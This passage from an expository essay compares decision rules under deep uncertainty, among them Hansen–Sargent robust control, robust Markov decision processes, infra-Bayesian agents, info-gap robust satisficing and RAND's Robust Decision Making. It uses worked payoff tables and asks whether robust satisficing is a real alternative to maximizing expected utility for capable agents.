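With θ = 50, the opponent's best move against A is to raise the probability of state 3 from 0.1 to about 0.54. This lowers A's expected value from 69 to about −2.9, and adding the opponent's penalty of 37.5 makes A worth 34.6. B's payoffs vary less, so the opponent gains less from distorting the probabilities. It raises the probability of state 3 only to about 0.22, and B is worth 60.2. The opponent can't affect C, which is still worth 40. B therefore has the highest value, as it does for any θ between about 9 and 217. A has the highest value above that range, and C below it.

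Nobody has to search for the opponent's best move, because the minimum has a closed form:

−θ log E<sub>q</sub>[exp(−u/θ)].

This formula takes the expectation under the best guess q and no longer includes an opponent. The option that scores highest on it also has the highest expected value of −exp(−u/θ) under q. That is ordinary expected utility with a different utility function, one that rises more and more slowly as u increases, which is how economists represent risk aversion. *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) points out this equivalence. An agent that fears its model is wrong would therefore rank A, B and C the same way as an agent that trusts its model but dislikes risk.

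To tell them apart, an observer also needs bets with known odds. Suppose again that a win is worth 100 and a loss 0, and that the agent's best guess for the chance of winning with the unknown urn is one half. With θ = 50, it values a bet on the known urn at 50 and a bet on the unknown urn at only about 28. An agent that was merely averse to risk would value the two equally. Strzalecki suggests using this difference to measure θ in experiments. Cautious choices alone are therefore weak evidence that capable agents will stop maximizing expected utility.

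The formula can also express two doubts that Hansen and Sargent distinguish. An agent may trust its list of models but be unsure how to weight them, or it may suspect that every model on the list is somewhat wrong, which is a worry about misspecification.

### Decisions in sequence

Most agents make many decisions, each of which affects the next. A robust Markov decision process is like the ones used in reinforcement learning, except that a set of distributions replaces the fixed probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The value of a state s is

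V(s) = max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>p∈P(s,a)</sub> [r(s, a) + γ Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s′)V(s′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and P(s, a) is the set of distributions over the next state s′. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, note that this is equivalent to a game between two players, in which one chooses the actions, the other chooses the probabilities, and one's gain is the other's loss. Engineers typically use such models to train an agent in a simulator and then run it in the physical world, with the sets covering small differences between the two.

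The formula works one state at a time, which requires an assumption called rectangularity, meaning that the opponent's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in another. This assumption can make the agent far too pessimistic. For example, suppose a route has two legs. In the wet season the first leg takes three hours and the second takes one, and in the dry season these times are swapped, so the trip takes four hours in either season. But an opponent that chooses the season separately for each leg can make the first wet and the second dry. The trip then takes six hours, so the agent will prefer a detour that always takes five.

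Dropping the rectangularity assumption also has drawbacks. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that finding the best robust policy is then NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The agent may also want to abandon its own plan halfway through. Economists sometimes prevent this by enlarging the set of models until it is rectangular, but Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, warn that the enlarged problem can become degenerate once the agent also fears misspecification.

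### Infra-Bayesianism

A robust Markov decision process usually takes its uncertainty sets as given. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of agents that have to learn them. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, and the pseudonymous Diffractor presented the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

Their starting point is that a Bayesian agent's guarantees generally require the truth to be among its hypotheses. Kosoy explained in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that this requirement fails because the agent has to work with all its hypotheses, which makes it more complex than any one of them. A complete description of the world would have to include the agent, so none of its hypotheses can be complete.

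An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore allowed to have gaps. For each action, it gives a set of distributions over what the agent might observe. Appel and Kosoy's example is a household robot that can describe moving objects with fairly exact probabilities but can describe people only with a wide range of them. The agent tries to learn which hypothesis is true and assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. Over T rounds, its regret is

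T × V* − (expected total reward),

where V* is the best reward per round that the true hypothesis guarantees. This is a modest standard, because it compares the agent with the best guarantee instead of with the best action in hindsight. The tougher standard is sometimes hopeless, since there are robust decision processes in which regret against the best action grows exponentially with the length of the task.

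Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that for a large class of repeated choices, regret on the modest standard grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case in which an algorithm can achieve this rate in polynomial time, but several small generalizations of that case are NP-hard. So even an agent with a lot of computing power may have to approximate.

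Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents had a definite prior.

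| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 |

Caution protected the agent from a disastrous prior, but the agent lost a lot of reward in safe worlds, where it avoided the better arm almost every time. The disaster also required a rather extreme prior. The results imply that pulling the arm that is better in safe worlds gains 0.4 on average in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a Bayesian would avoid it if it put the chance of a risky world above about 4 percent. Both agents also had the true world among their hypotheses, so the experiment tests a badly wrong prior, which is an easier problem than the one that motivates the theory.

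### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that these rules are too cautious. Maximin would choose C over a policy F that paid 1,000 in states 1 and 2 and 39 in state 3, because C pays one unit more in state 3, the least likely state. Few people would defend that choice, and the rules that rely partly on the best guess avoid it. In the version with a mixing weight, C beats F only if e is above 0.998. In Hansen and Sargent's version with θ = 50, F is worth about 154 and C is worth 40.

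A second reply is that an agent can learn that some bad outcomes are unlikely. It would be absurd to plan lunch around the possibility of having a stroke in the next minute. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn a hypothesis that puts a low upper bound on the chance of a stroke, and it then assumes the worst only within that bound. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses will also do well in a friendly world, because a friendly world satisfies hypotheses with better guarantees.

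This works only if the agent has those hypotheses. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, the agent knew only that the first arm's chance of paying lay between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second's lay between 0.4 and 0.8, and that both could change at every step. It always pulled the second arm, and would have done so no matter how well the first paid. That makes sense if an adversary is setting the chances, but it is wasteful if nobody is.

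So a lot depends on who chooses the set and how. If we add the fourth state from earlier, in which C yields −200, maximin no longer picks C. The rule doesn't specify whether to include that state. One reply, which economists use to choose θ, is that the agent should guard only against distortions it could have failed to detect in its data. At θ = 50, the opponent's distortion against B would take about 44 observations to detect at odds of 20 to 1, and its distortion against A about four. An agent whose best guess has matched a thousand similar cases should therefore use a higher θ.

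This is a good answer for an agent in a familiar environment, but an agent can't learn from old data how a new environment will differ. The penalty also doesn't protect against states to which the best guess gives zero probability. Any distribution that gives such a state positive probability has infinite relative entropy, so the opponent can never choose it. None of the rules here protect against a state that nobody has thought of.

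Critics also object that worst-case rules ignore intermediate results. If A paid 60 in state 2 instead of 20, its worst result would still be −50 and its largest regret would still be 90, so maximin and minimax regret would rate it no higher. But its value under Hansen and Sargent's rule would rise from 34.6 to 42.6. As Strzalecki explains, an agent using that rule considers every distribution and gives more weight to those near its best guess. The objection is strong against maximin and minimax regret, which use no probabilities, but much weaker against Hansen and Sargent's rule.

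### Guarantees without a threshold

These rules maximize rather than satisfice, even though picking C for its guaranteed 40 can look like settling for something safe. A maximin agent maximizes the worst result, so it would switch to another policy that yielded 41 in every state, while a satisficer with a threshold of 30 could stay with C. The other rules maximize the lowest expected utility in a set or the expected utility after an opponent's distortions, or they minimize the largest regret, which is the same as maximizing its negative.

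Hansen and Sargent have described their aim in satisficing terms. Ben-Haim quotes a passage from their 2008 book in which they want a decision rule that is "good enough" for every model in a set, even if it is optimal for none. But their formula sets no threshold for "good enough", and an agent that follows it will always take a slightly higher value if one is available. Capable agents that used these rules would be more robust than an agent that trusts a single model, but they would still be maximizers.

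## Robust satisficing: how the rule works and how it has been tested

In robust satisficing, the agent starts with the result it needs and looks for the option that would still deliver it if its beliefs were badly wrong. Under a worst-case rule, the agent instead starts with how wrong its beliefs might be and chooses the option with the best guaranteed result. Engineers, policy analysts and operations researchers have each built a version of robust satisficing. They measure "badly wrong" in different ways, and the measure used can change which option the agent chooses.

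### The info-gap rule

Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, calls his version of robust satisficing info-gap decision theory. An info-gap is the difference between what an agent knows and what it would need to know to choose responsibly. The agent goes through four steps.

1. It estimates whatever it is unsure about, such as a price or a set of probabilities.
2. It surrounds the estimate with nested sets of possible errors. The set U(h) contains every value within a distance h of the estimate, so U(0) contains only the estimate itself and the sets grow as h increases.
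3. It sets a threshold T, the lowest result it can accept.
4. For each option, it finds the largest h at which even the worst value in U(h) leaves the result at or above T. This h is the option's robustness, and the agent picks the option that has the most.

If G(a, u) is the result of option a when the uncertain quantity has the value u, the robustness of a is the largest h for which

min<sub>u∈U(h)</sub> G(a, u) ≥ T.

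At no point does the agent have to judge how likely an error of a given size is.

In the payoff table, the uncertain quantity is the set of probabilities. Suppose again that the true distribution puts weight 1 − e on the agent's best guess and e on some other distribution. The worst expected value is then 69 − 119e for policy A, 63 − 43e for B and 40 for C. The largest error allowed for each policy is the largest e at which its worst expected value still meets the threshold.

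| Threshold | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Robustness of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0.03 | falls short | falls short |
| 60 | 0.08 | 0.07 | falls short |
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.30 | falls short |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

"Falls short" means the policy misses the threshold even if the best guess is right. An agent that needs 60 picks A, and an agent that needs 50 picks B. The choice switches from B to A at a threshold of about 59.6. An agent that needs 40 picks C, which delivers 40 however wrong the probabilities are.

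### What a higher threshold costs

One of the two parts of Ben-Haim's trade-off theorem is that raising the threshold never makes an option more robust. If a policy yields at least 60 for every value in a set, it also yields at least 50 for all of them, so the largest set it can tolerate with a threshold of 50 is at least as big as the largest with a threshold of 60.

An option also has no robustness for achieving exactly its estimated result. A's estimated value is 69, so if the agent needs 69, the smallest shift of probability toward state 3 makes A fall short. This holds only if a larger error can always make the result worse. C is an exception because it gives the same result in every state, so errors in the probabilities can't make that result worse.

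Ben-Haim sums up the theorem as "Satisficing is more robust than optimizing." This is true in that an agent can rely on getting 50 more than it can rely on getting 69. But the theorem applies to every option, not only the one that looks best, so B has no robustness at 63 either. For an agent that needs 60, A is both the estimated optimum and the most robust policy. The robust satisficer and the maximizer choose differently only if the two policies' robustness curves cross and the agent needs less than the level where they cross.

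### A forager's choice

Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, apply the rule to an animal that must either keep feeding where it is or move to another patch. Say the animal has 60 minutes left to feed. It expects to gain 10 joules a minute if it stays and 14 if it moves, but moving uses 100 joules. It should then gain 600 joules by staying and 60 × 14 − 100 = 740 joules by moving. Standard optimal foraging theory predicts that the animal will move.

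In the info-gap version, each rate may differ from its estimate by up to a fraction h. The worst case is that both rates are lower by that fraction, so staying yields 600(1 − h) and moving yields 840(1 − h) − 100. If the animal needs G joules to survive, the robustness of each choice is

staying: 1 − G/600

moving: 1 − (G + 100)/840.

| Joules needed | Robustness of staying | Robustness of moving |
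|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 250 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The curves cross where the need equals the energy used to move times the current rate, divided by the difference between the rates. Here that is 100 × 10/4 = 250 joules. For needs below that, staying is more robust, even though moving has the higher estimate.

This is because the energy used in moving is certain, while the gain is only an estimate. If both rates turn out 72 percent lower than expected, staying yields 168 joules and moving about 135, so an animal that needs 150 survives only by staying. An animal that needs 400 can't survive errors that large either way. It has to rely on the errors being smaller, in which case the better patch provides more than enough extra energy to make up for the journey. The model therefore predicts that animals that need little energy will stay and those that need more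 will move. Carmel and Ben-Haim use it to explain why many animals stay in a patch longer than the standard theory predicts.

However, the result depends on measuring errors as percentages. A 50 percent error lowers the new patch's rate by 7 joules a minute but the old patch's by only 5. If each rate could instead be wrong by the same number of joules a minute, staying would tolerate an error of up to 10 − G/60 and moving up to 12.3 − G/60, so moving would be more robust whatever the animal needs. The info-gap rule doesn't determine which measure is right. An animal probably knows its own patch better than distant ones, which would be a good reason to allow for larger errors elsewhere, but this requires a judgment about which errors are likely, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

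### Is it maximin, and does it look far enough?

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006. His *Review 2-2022* (Sniedovich, 2022) repeats his main charges, including that info-gap is Wald's maximin rule under another name.

Sniedovich is right mathematically that robust satisficing is a form of maximin. Imagine that the agent chooses an option and a distance h, and an opponent then picks the worst value in U(h). The agent scores h if the result meets the threshold and minus infinity if it doesn't. The best score the agent can guarantee is the robustness of its most robust option, so a robust satisficer is playing maximin in this game. In a 2011 paper, Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe a robust satisficer's choice as a worst-case choice, or a worst-case choice as robust satisficing, by picking a suitable h or threshold.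 According to Sniedovich, Ben-Haim still disputed in a 2019 book chapter that the models are maximin models.

Ben-Haim replies that the two rules can still lead an agent to different choices because they require different information. Suppose an agent believes that e could be as high as 0.2. The worst expected values are then 45.2 for A, 54.4 for B and 40 for C, so an agent following the worst-case rule picks B. If the agent needs 50, a robust satisficer also picks B. But if it needs 65, B would fail even if the best guess were exactly right, so a robust satisficer picks A, which succeeds as long as e is no more than 0.03. The worst-case agent still picks B because its rule ignores how much the agent needs.

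So which rule is better depends on what the agent knows. The builders of a bridge may know what load it has to carry but not how far off their estimate of the steel's strength could be, and then a threshold is easier to defend than a limit on the errors. The charge that info-gap is maximin is therefore less serious than Sniedovich suggests, but some objections to maximin also apply to info-gap. Robustness depends only on the worst value in each set, and missing the threshold by one unit counts the same as missing it by a thousand.

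His other main charge, which is more serious, is that info-gap robustness reinvents the "radius of stability", which engineers have used since the 1960s to check a system against small disturbances. The radius is the distance from the system's normal setting to the nearest setting at which it becomes unstable. But under deep uncertainty the agent's estimate may be little more than a guess, and the agent has no reason to think the truth is anywhere near it.

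Suppose a quantity lies somewhere between 0 and 1,000 and the agent's estimate is 50. Plan X works if the quantity is between 40 and 60. Plan Y works everywhere except between 55 and 56. X has a robustness of 10, measured from the estimate, and Y has a robustness of 5, so the info-gap rule picks X, which fails across 98 percent of the range. If the estimate were 500, the rule would pick Y, because X would fail even if the estimate were exactly right, while Y would have a robustness of 444.

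Carmel and Ben-Haim stress that the sets in an info-gap model are unbounded, so there is no largest set and no overall worst case. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the calculation for each option stops at the first failure, and whatever happens further out doesn't affect the choice. Ben-Haim has also proved that the more robust option is more likely to succeed under certain conditions, but he acknowledges that this isn't true in general. Info-gap is therefore a reasonable rule for an agent with a decent estimate of unknown accuracy. The agents that most need an alternative to maximizing are those that can hardly model their world, and info-gap is much less useful to them.

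Sniedovich had raised a further problem in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), when discussing Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso's case for robust satisficing. The theory takes the threshold as given, but an agent can't sensibly decide what is good enough until it knows how much robustness it would lose by setting a higher threshold. An agent can work out its robustness at many thresholds, as in the table for A, B and C, and then choose the combination it prefers, but the rule provides no way to make that choice. Survival sets the threshold for a foraging animal, whereas investors and governments seldom have such a clear line between enough and too little.

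### Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds

The 2010 review also points out that analysts had been looking for decisions with the widest range of satisfactory outcomes since at least 1972, without measuring anything from a central estimate. The simplest way to do this is to count the states in which each option meets the threshold.

| Threshold | States where A meets it | States where B meets it | States where C meets it | Choice |
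|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | 3 | C |

An ambitious agent picks A and a modest one picks C, much as before. The count uses no estimate, so a bad estimate can't affect the choice. But the count gives state 3 the same weight as state 1, even though the agent thinks state 1 is seven times as likely.

Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a far more elaborate method called Robust Decision Making. Mogensen and Thorstad explain it through a climate study in which Robalino and Lempert asked when governments should add subsidies for low-emission technology to a carbon tax.

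Robalino and Lempert first built a simulation of an economy in which many energy users choose between technologies. The users have different tastes and imperfect information. They learn about a new technology from others who have tried it, and its cost may fall as more of them adopt it. Robalino and Lempert compared a tax, a subsidy, and the two together. Each policy adjusts to events. For example, the subsidy ends once low-emission technology has half the market, or after 15 years if its share has not reached a fifth.

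The simulation had dozens of parameters, and nobody knew the right values for many of them. Robalino and Lempert gave each of these uncertain parameters a plausible range rather than a probability distribution. They then used a search algorithm to find 1,611 varied combinations of values that fitted what was known, such as current emissions and the market shares of existing technologies. Each combination described a possible future. Emissions in the most polluting future were more than ten times those in the cleanest.

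They next identified the five parameters that mattered most, varied them while holding the other parameters at their averages, and calculated each policy's regret in the resulting scenarios. The tax alone did better when users had similar tastes, learned little from one another, and gained little from falling costs. In most other conditions, the combined policy did better. They then searched about 5,000 more combinations for counterexamples. Apart from the exceptions they already knew of, the tax alone did better only in cases such as those with little or no learning, or those where the cost of energy had no effect on growth.

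Robalino and Lempert used probabilities only at the end, to work out what someone would have to believe to prefer each policy. The combined policy was preferable for anyone who gave at least a moderate probability both to serious climate damage and to strong effects from learning and falling costs. People who disagreed about the exact probabilities could therefore still agree on what to do. Info-gap analysis doesn't show which beliefs favour which option, because it measures how far the truth can be from one estimate.

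The method is more a way of exploring a decision than a rule for making one. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that it "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. Analysts can add a threshold, for example by choosing the policy whose regret stays below a set level in the widest range of futures. Robalino and Lempert looked for a policy with low regret across many assumptions without setting a threshold, so their study is an example of robustness without satisficing. It also can't show that robust policies do better in practice, because the same simulation generated the futures and scored the policies.

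A simulation can contain only what somebody put into it. Mogensen and Thorstad note that simulating many futures and inviting people to propose new ones reduces unawareness, though some will always remain. They consider the argument that an option that does acceptably in every future the agent has thought of is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in the others, but they aren't sure they would endorse it. Policy C is a reason to doubt this argument, since it meets a threshold of 30 in all three listed states but yields −200 in the unlisted fourth.

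### Fragility

Info-gap draws a sharp line at the threshold. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, use a measure that takes account of how far an option falls short. The agent sets a target T for its expected reward and starts from a distribution q, normally the one in its data. The fragility of option a is the smallest number k, zero or above, for which

T − E<sub>p</sub>[u(a)] ≤ k × d(p, q)

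for every possible distribution p. The left side is the shortfall below the target if p is the truth, and d(p, q) is the distance between p and q. Low fragility means that the shortfall can grow only slowly as the truth moves away from the data. The agent picks the option with the lowest fragility.

Long, Sim and Zhou measure distance by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn q into p. If the three states in the payoff table are equally far apart, this is the share of probability that the best guess puts in the wrong states. For a target of 50, the fragility is about 123 for A and 33 for B. C's fragility is infinite because C misses the target even if the best guess is right. The agent therefore picks B, which has the lowest fragility. If the best guess misplaces half of the probability, these fragilities limit the shortfall to about 61 for A and 17 for B. The actual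 worst-case shortfalls are slightly smaller, at 56 for A and 12 for B.

Robust optimization, the usual method in operations research, applies the worst-case rule to every distribution within a fixed radius of the data. On the payoff table, it selects A at a radius of 0.05, B at 0.1 and C at 0.5. It gives no guarantee if the true distribution lies outside the radius. Fragility gives a guarantee for every distribution, though the guarantee weakens steadily as the distance from the data grows. It also requires choosing a target instead of a radius, and a manager may find it easier to say "90 percent of what we think we could earn" than to say how far the data might be from the truth.

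Sim, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* that for any radius used in robust optimization, there is a target at which robust satisficing has the same solutions. Any advantage of robust satisficing must therefore come from targets being easier to choose well than radii, or from solutions that no radius would have produced.

### Results on new data

Long, Sim and Zhou tested their method on a portfolio problem and a problem of managing inventory across a network. They report that it improved results on new data by several measures and reduced the optimizer's curse. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) extends the method to a wider class of problems. It cites evidence that the method generally beats robust optimization when researchers choose both the target and the radius by cross-validation, which means trying several values on data held back from fitting.

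In one of Sim and colleagues' tests, an investor buys wine and sells it later. They took the prices of 27 vintages between 1952 and 1980, estimated from 22 of them how price depends on weather and age, and used each method to invest in the other five. They repeated this 100 times with different splits.

The ordinary method predicts each price and then maximizes, which puts all the money into the vintage with the highest predicted return. In one example this was the 1962, with a predicted return of 2.49 for every 1 spent. It returned 2.17, and three of the other four vintages did better. A robust satisficer whose target was 60 percent of the best predicted result divided its money equally among the five and received 2.25. This is the same equal-weight rule that did well against optimized stock portfolios, but here it follows from a modest target instead of being assumed from the start.

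Over all the splits, robust satisficing had higher average returns than the ordinary method when the target was between about 80 and 100 percent of the predicted best. Robust optimization also helped, but only within a range of radii that would have been hard to guess beforehand. The best results came from an extended version that also guards against errors in the estimated effects of weather and age. With one choice of settings, its average return was over 2 percent higher than the ordinary method's, and its standard deviation was 13 percent lower.

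These gains are small and probably slightly overstated, because Sim and colleagues identified the good settings from results on the test vintages, which is itself open to the optimizer's curse. They also had no data on what an investor would have paid for the wine, so they generated the costs at random, between 30 and 60 percent of the later price.

Their other test used nearly ten years of sales data from a cosmetics company. The task was to price four skin-care products using only 50 to 250 past observations. Across five groups of products and five sample sizes, the extended method earned more than the ordinary one in 20 of 25 experiments. The average gain across all 25 was 4.3 percent, and the largest was 13.9 percent, in a case with 50 observations. The advantage generally shrank as the data increased.

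Both tests compared the methods by average return or revenue, which is what a maximizer tries to increase, rather than by how often they cleared a threshold. They show that an agent with little data can earn more on average by aiming for less than its model predicts it can get.

But the losing method was a maximizer that treated its estimates as correct, and a better-calibrated one might have done as well. The pricing test gives some reason to doubt that calibration is easy. Sim and colleagues also tried ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated effects toward zero. It predicted demand more accurately than ordinary regression, but the prices based on it earned less on average. Greater overall accuracy doesn't help if the remaining errors are the ones that most affect the decision.

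The pricing test was also easier than acting in an unpredictable world. Sim and colleagues fitted a linear demand model to all the sales data, treated it as the truth, and had each method estimate a model of the same form from a small sample. The retailer could therefore get the model's numbers wrong but always had the right kind of model, and customers' behavior never changed. The results are good evidence that robust satisficing helps with estimation error, but much weaker evidence that it helps with misspecified models and no evidence that it helps with unawareness.

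The targets in these tests also differ from a forager's need. An animal that needs 150 joules still needs 150 when it finds a richer patch. Sim and colleagues set their targets at or somewhat below the best result the model predicts, so an agent using their method would raise its target whenever it discovered a way to earn more.

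## Whether robust satisficing is a rival to maximizing or a form of it

A maximizer could adopt robust satisficing because of the wine and skin-care results without changing its aims. Schwartz and colleagues go further and claim that in a radically uncertain world, robust satisficing itself, rather than maximizing expected utility, is the standard of rational choice.

### Choosing a college

Their main example is a high-school senior choosing between colleges. The textbook method is to score each college on everything she cares about, weight the scores by importance, and pick the highest total. But she may misjudge the biology department, her interests may change, and she can't know whether she will get along with her roommate. Any probabilities she assigned to these things would be made up. Schwartz and colleagues think she should instead decide what would be good enough, then pick the college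 that would still provide it if she were badly wrong. If Brown has three field biologists and Swarthmore has one, Brown could lose two and still have someone for her to study with.

A cleverer student would have the same problem, because the information she needs doesn't exist. If she could find it but doing so would take too long, robust satisficing would be only a practical substitute for maximizing. Schwartz and colleagues regard it as the norm where no amount of inquiry would help, though they concede that the boundary between the two cases is blurry.

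A critic could reply that an agent should count robustness among the things she values and maximize the total. Schwartz and colleagues answer that robustness describes her confidence before the outcome and isn't part of the outcome: "you can deposit cash in the bank, but not confidence." A total that included robustness would also depend on estimates that might be wrong.

Even if Schwartz and colleagues are right that an agent can't maximize expected utility, it doesn't follow that she should satisfice robustly. She could use maximin, which doesn't need probabilities either. They object that maximin insures against the worst case, which she may be unable to identify, whereas she wants an acceptable result in as many cases as possible.

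But comparing numbers of cases is hard without also considering their probabilities. Suppose Brown's three biologists share a laboratory and would all leave together, while Swarthmore's one biologist has just bought a house near campus. Counting professors would then mislead the student. The count is a good guide only if departures are about equally likely at both colleges and fairly independent of one another.

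### Do larger ranges need probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad raise this worry in a general form. Saying that one plan is acceptable across "more" possibilities than another requires a measure of how large a set of possibilities is, and such a measure looks very much like a probability. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured the robustness of a first step by the share of acceptable later plans it leaves open. They noted that this is equivalent to giving every plan the same probability, with a utility of 1 for acceptable plans and 0 for the rest.

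An agent could try to avoid this by counting probability distributions instead of outcomes. Savage had an argument against that move. Suppose the agent can't decide whether the chance of state 1 in the payoff table is 0.7 or 0.5, and gives the two answers equal weight. Its overall chance of state 1 is then

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6.

If state 2 is twice as likely as state 3 on both answers, the agent has a complete distribution after all. The original reason not to maximize no longer applies, so the agent can maximize, which here means picking B.

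Mogensen and Thorstad reply that weights are probabilities only if they apply to a sample space, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Some philosophers think that when evidence is poor, even an ideally rational agent should have a set of probability distributions as its state of belief. On this view, no member of the set is the correct one, so a measure of how many members favor a plan isn't a probability that the plan is right.

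This reply protects only some versions of robust satisficing. Policy analysts often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists. They also usually count possible futures, exactly one of which will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad admit that the charge of smuggling in probabilities is harder to answer in such cases. The info-gap rule measures distance from an estimate rather than counting, but it still needs a judgment about which errors are comparable, as the choice between percentages and joules showed in the forager example.

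### Why "good enough" instead of "best"?

Even an agent that has a suitable measure needs a reason to satisfice, because it could instead use a robust rule that has no threshold. Martin Starr proposed such a rule, the domain criterion, in 1966. It gives equal weight to every possible probability distribution and picks the option that is best on the largest share of them. In the payoff table, that option is B.

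| | Share of distributions on which it is best | Share on which it is worth at least 50 | Share on which it is worth at least 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 13% | 21% | 30% |
| Policy B | 67% | 55% | 80% |
| Policy C | 20% | 0% | 100% |

A robust satisficer uses one of the other two columns. It picks B if it needs 50 and C if it needs 40.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend the threshold by treating each distribution as a voter. Starr's rule is then plurality voting, in which each voter picks one favorite, while robust satisficing is approval voting, in which each voter picks every option they find acceptable.

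Plurality voting can go wrong when similar options split the vote. In their example, 60 percent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If the ballot instead has two combined policies, one with a larger subsidy, the 60 percent may split evenly between them. The tax alone then wins with 40 percent, although most voters still prefer either combined policy. Under approval voting, most people who accept one combined policy will accept the other, so each gets about 60 percent and the tax alone still loses.

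This matters more for an agent than for an electorate because the agent decides what counts as a separate option. If it split B into four slightly different versions that shared B's 67 percent equally, each would have about 17 percent, and Starr's rule would pick C.

The defense works only if the threshold is fixed. Policy analysts often define "good enough" as low regret, which means a new option can turn a winning policy into a losing one, as policy E did under minimax regret. Lempert and colleagues favor regret because decision makers don't want to look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad think it is more important to avoid vote-splitting. They also argue that some thresholds are absolute. For example, a runaway greenhouse effect would be a catastrophe even if we learned that nothing could have prevented it.

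They acknowledge that some other voting method without a threshold might do better still. One obvious candidate scores each option by its expected utility under each distribution and picks the option with the highest total. Dividing an option into versions doesn't lower its scores, so this method avoids vote-splitting too. But the option with the highest total also has the highest expected utility on the average of the distributions. The voting analogy is therefore a good argument for preferring robust satisficing to Starr's rule, but it gives no reason to prefer robust satisficing to maximizing expected utility.

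### A utility function with one step

A simpler argument makes one kind of satisficer a maximizer by definition. Let an outcome have a utility of 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Expected utility is then

1 × P(reaches the threshold) + 0 × P(falls short) = P(reaches the threshold).

So an agent that picks the option most likely to be good enough is maximizing expected utility. With the best-guess probabilities and a threshold of 50, the expected utilities are 0.7 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C.

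This fairly describes an animal that starves below 150 joules and gains nothing from a surplus, but it poorly describes an agent that values 100 more than 70, as the payoff table assumes. If that agent picks B because B is likelier to reach 50, it gives up expected utility, judged by its own values. We could still write down a function that it maximizes, but we can do that for almost any rule. Mogensen and Thorstad's example is tallying, where an agent counts the points on which each option beats the other and chooses the option with the higher count. Tallying maximizes a sum, but hardly anyone would cite it as a case of maximizing utility. Calling an agent a maximizer is informative only if we have some independent idea of what it values.

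### When robustness is a good bet

The step function also requires probabilities, which a robust satisficer may not have. Ben-Haim has proved several "proxy theorems" that give conditions under which the more robust option is also more likely to succeed, whether or not the agent knows the probabilities.

One of his examples is a forager that knows how much food its present site provides but has only a rough idea of how much another does. Suppose it has ten hours left, gets 100 calories an hour where it is, and expects 110 an hour at the other site. It can move after one hour or after four. If it needs 970 calories, moving after four hours is enough as long as the new site yields at least 95 an hour, since 4 × 100 + 6 × 95 = 970. Moving after one hour is enough only if the new site yields at least about 96.7. The later move tolerates a larger error, and it succeeds whenever the earlier move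 does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are. Staying all day would be safer still. If the forager needs 1,030 calories, the new site must yield 105 an hour after a late move and about 103.3 after an early one, so moving early is the better choice.

The argument works because success depends on a single unknown number, and a higher number is always better. It also requires that neither the number's true distribution nor the agent's sets of possible errors depend on what the agent chooses. A more general theorem allows the choice to affect both, as long as they change in compatible ways, a condition Ben-Haim calls coherence.

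Without these conditions, the more robust option can be less likely to succeed. The info-gap rule preferred plan X, which worked only between 40 and 60, to plan Y, which failed only between 55 and 56. If every value up to 1,000 is equally likely, X succeeds 2 percent of the time and Y 99.9 percent. The theorem doesn't apply here because a higher number is sometimes better and sometimes worse. With several unknown numbers, each option can succeed in cases where the other fails, so which is more likely to succeed depends on the probabilities of those cases.

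Ben-Haim notes that an agent can often combine several unknowns into one, such as the total return on a portfolio. But the distribution of that total usually depends on which portfolio the agent picks, so the agent needs coherence, and it can't check for coherence without knowing something about the distribution. He suggests that trial and error could lead agents to suitable error sets, since agents with suitable sets survive more often, but he doesn't model the process. It is plausible for animals that face the same problem for many generations, but less plausible for a choice that nobody has faced before.

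The theorems make it harder to see robust satisficing as a rival to maximizing. Where they apply, a robust satisficer makes a choice that would also suit a maximizer with a one-step utility function, and the only difference is that the satisficer needs less information to make it. The two can choose differently when the theorems don't apply, but the robust satisficer may then be less likely to get what it needs.

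### Wald's complete class theorem

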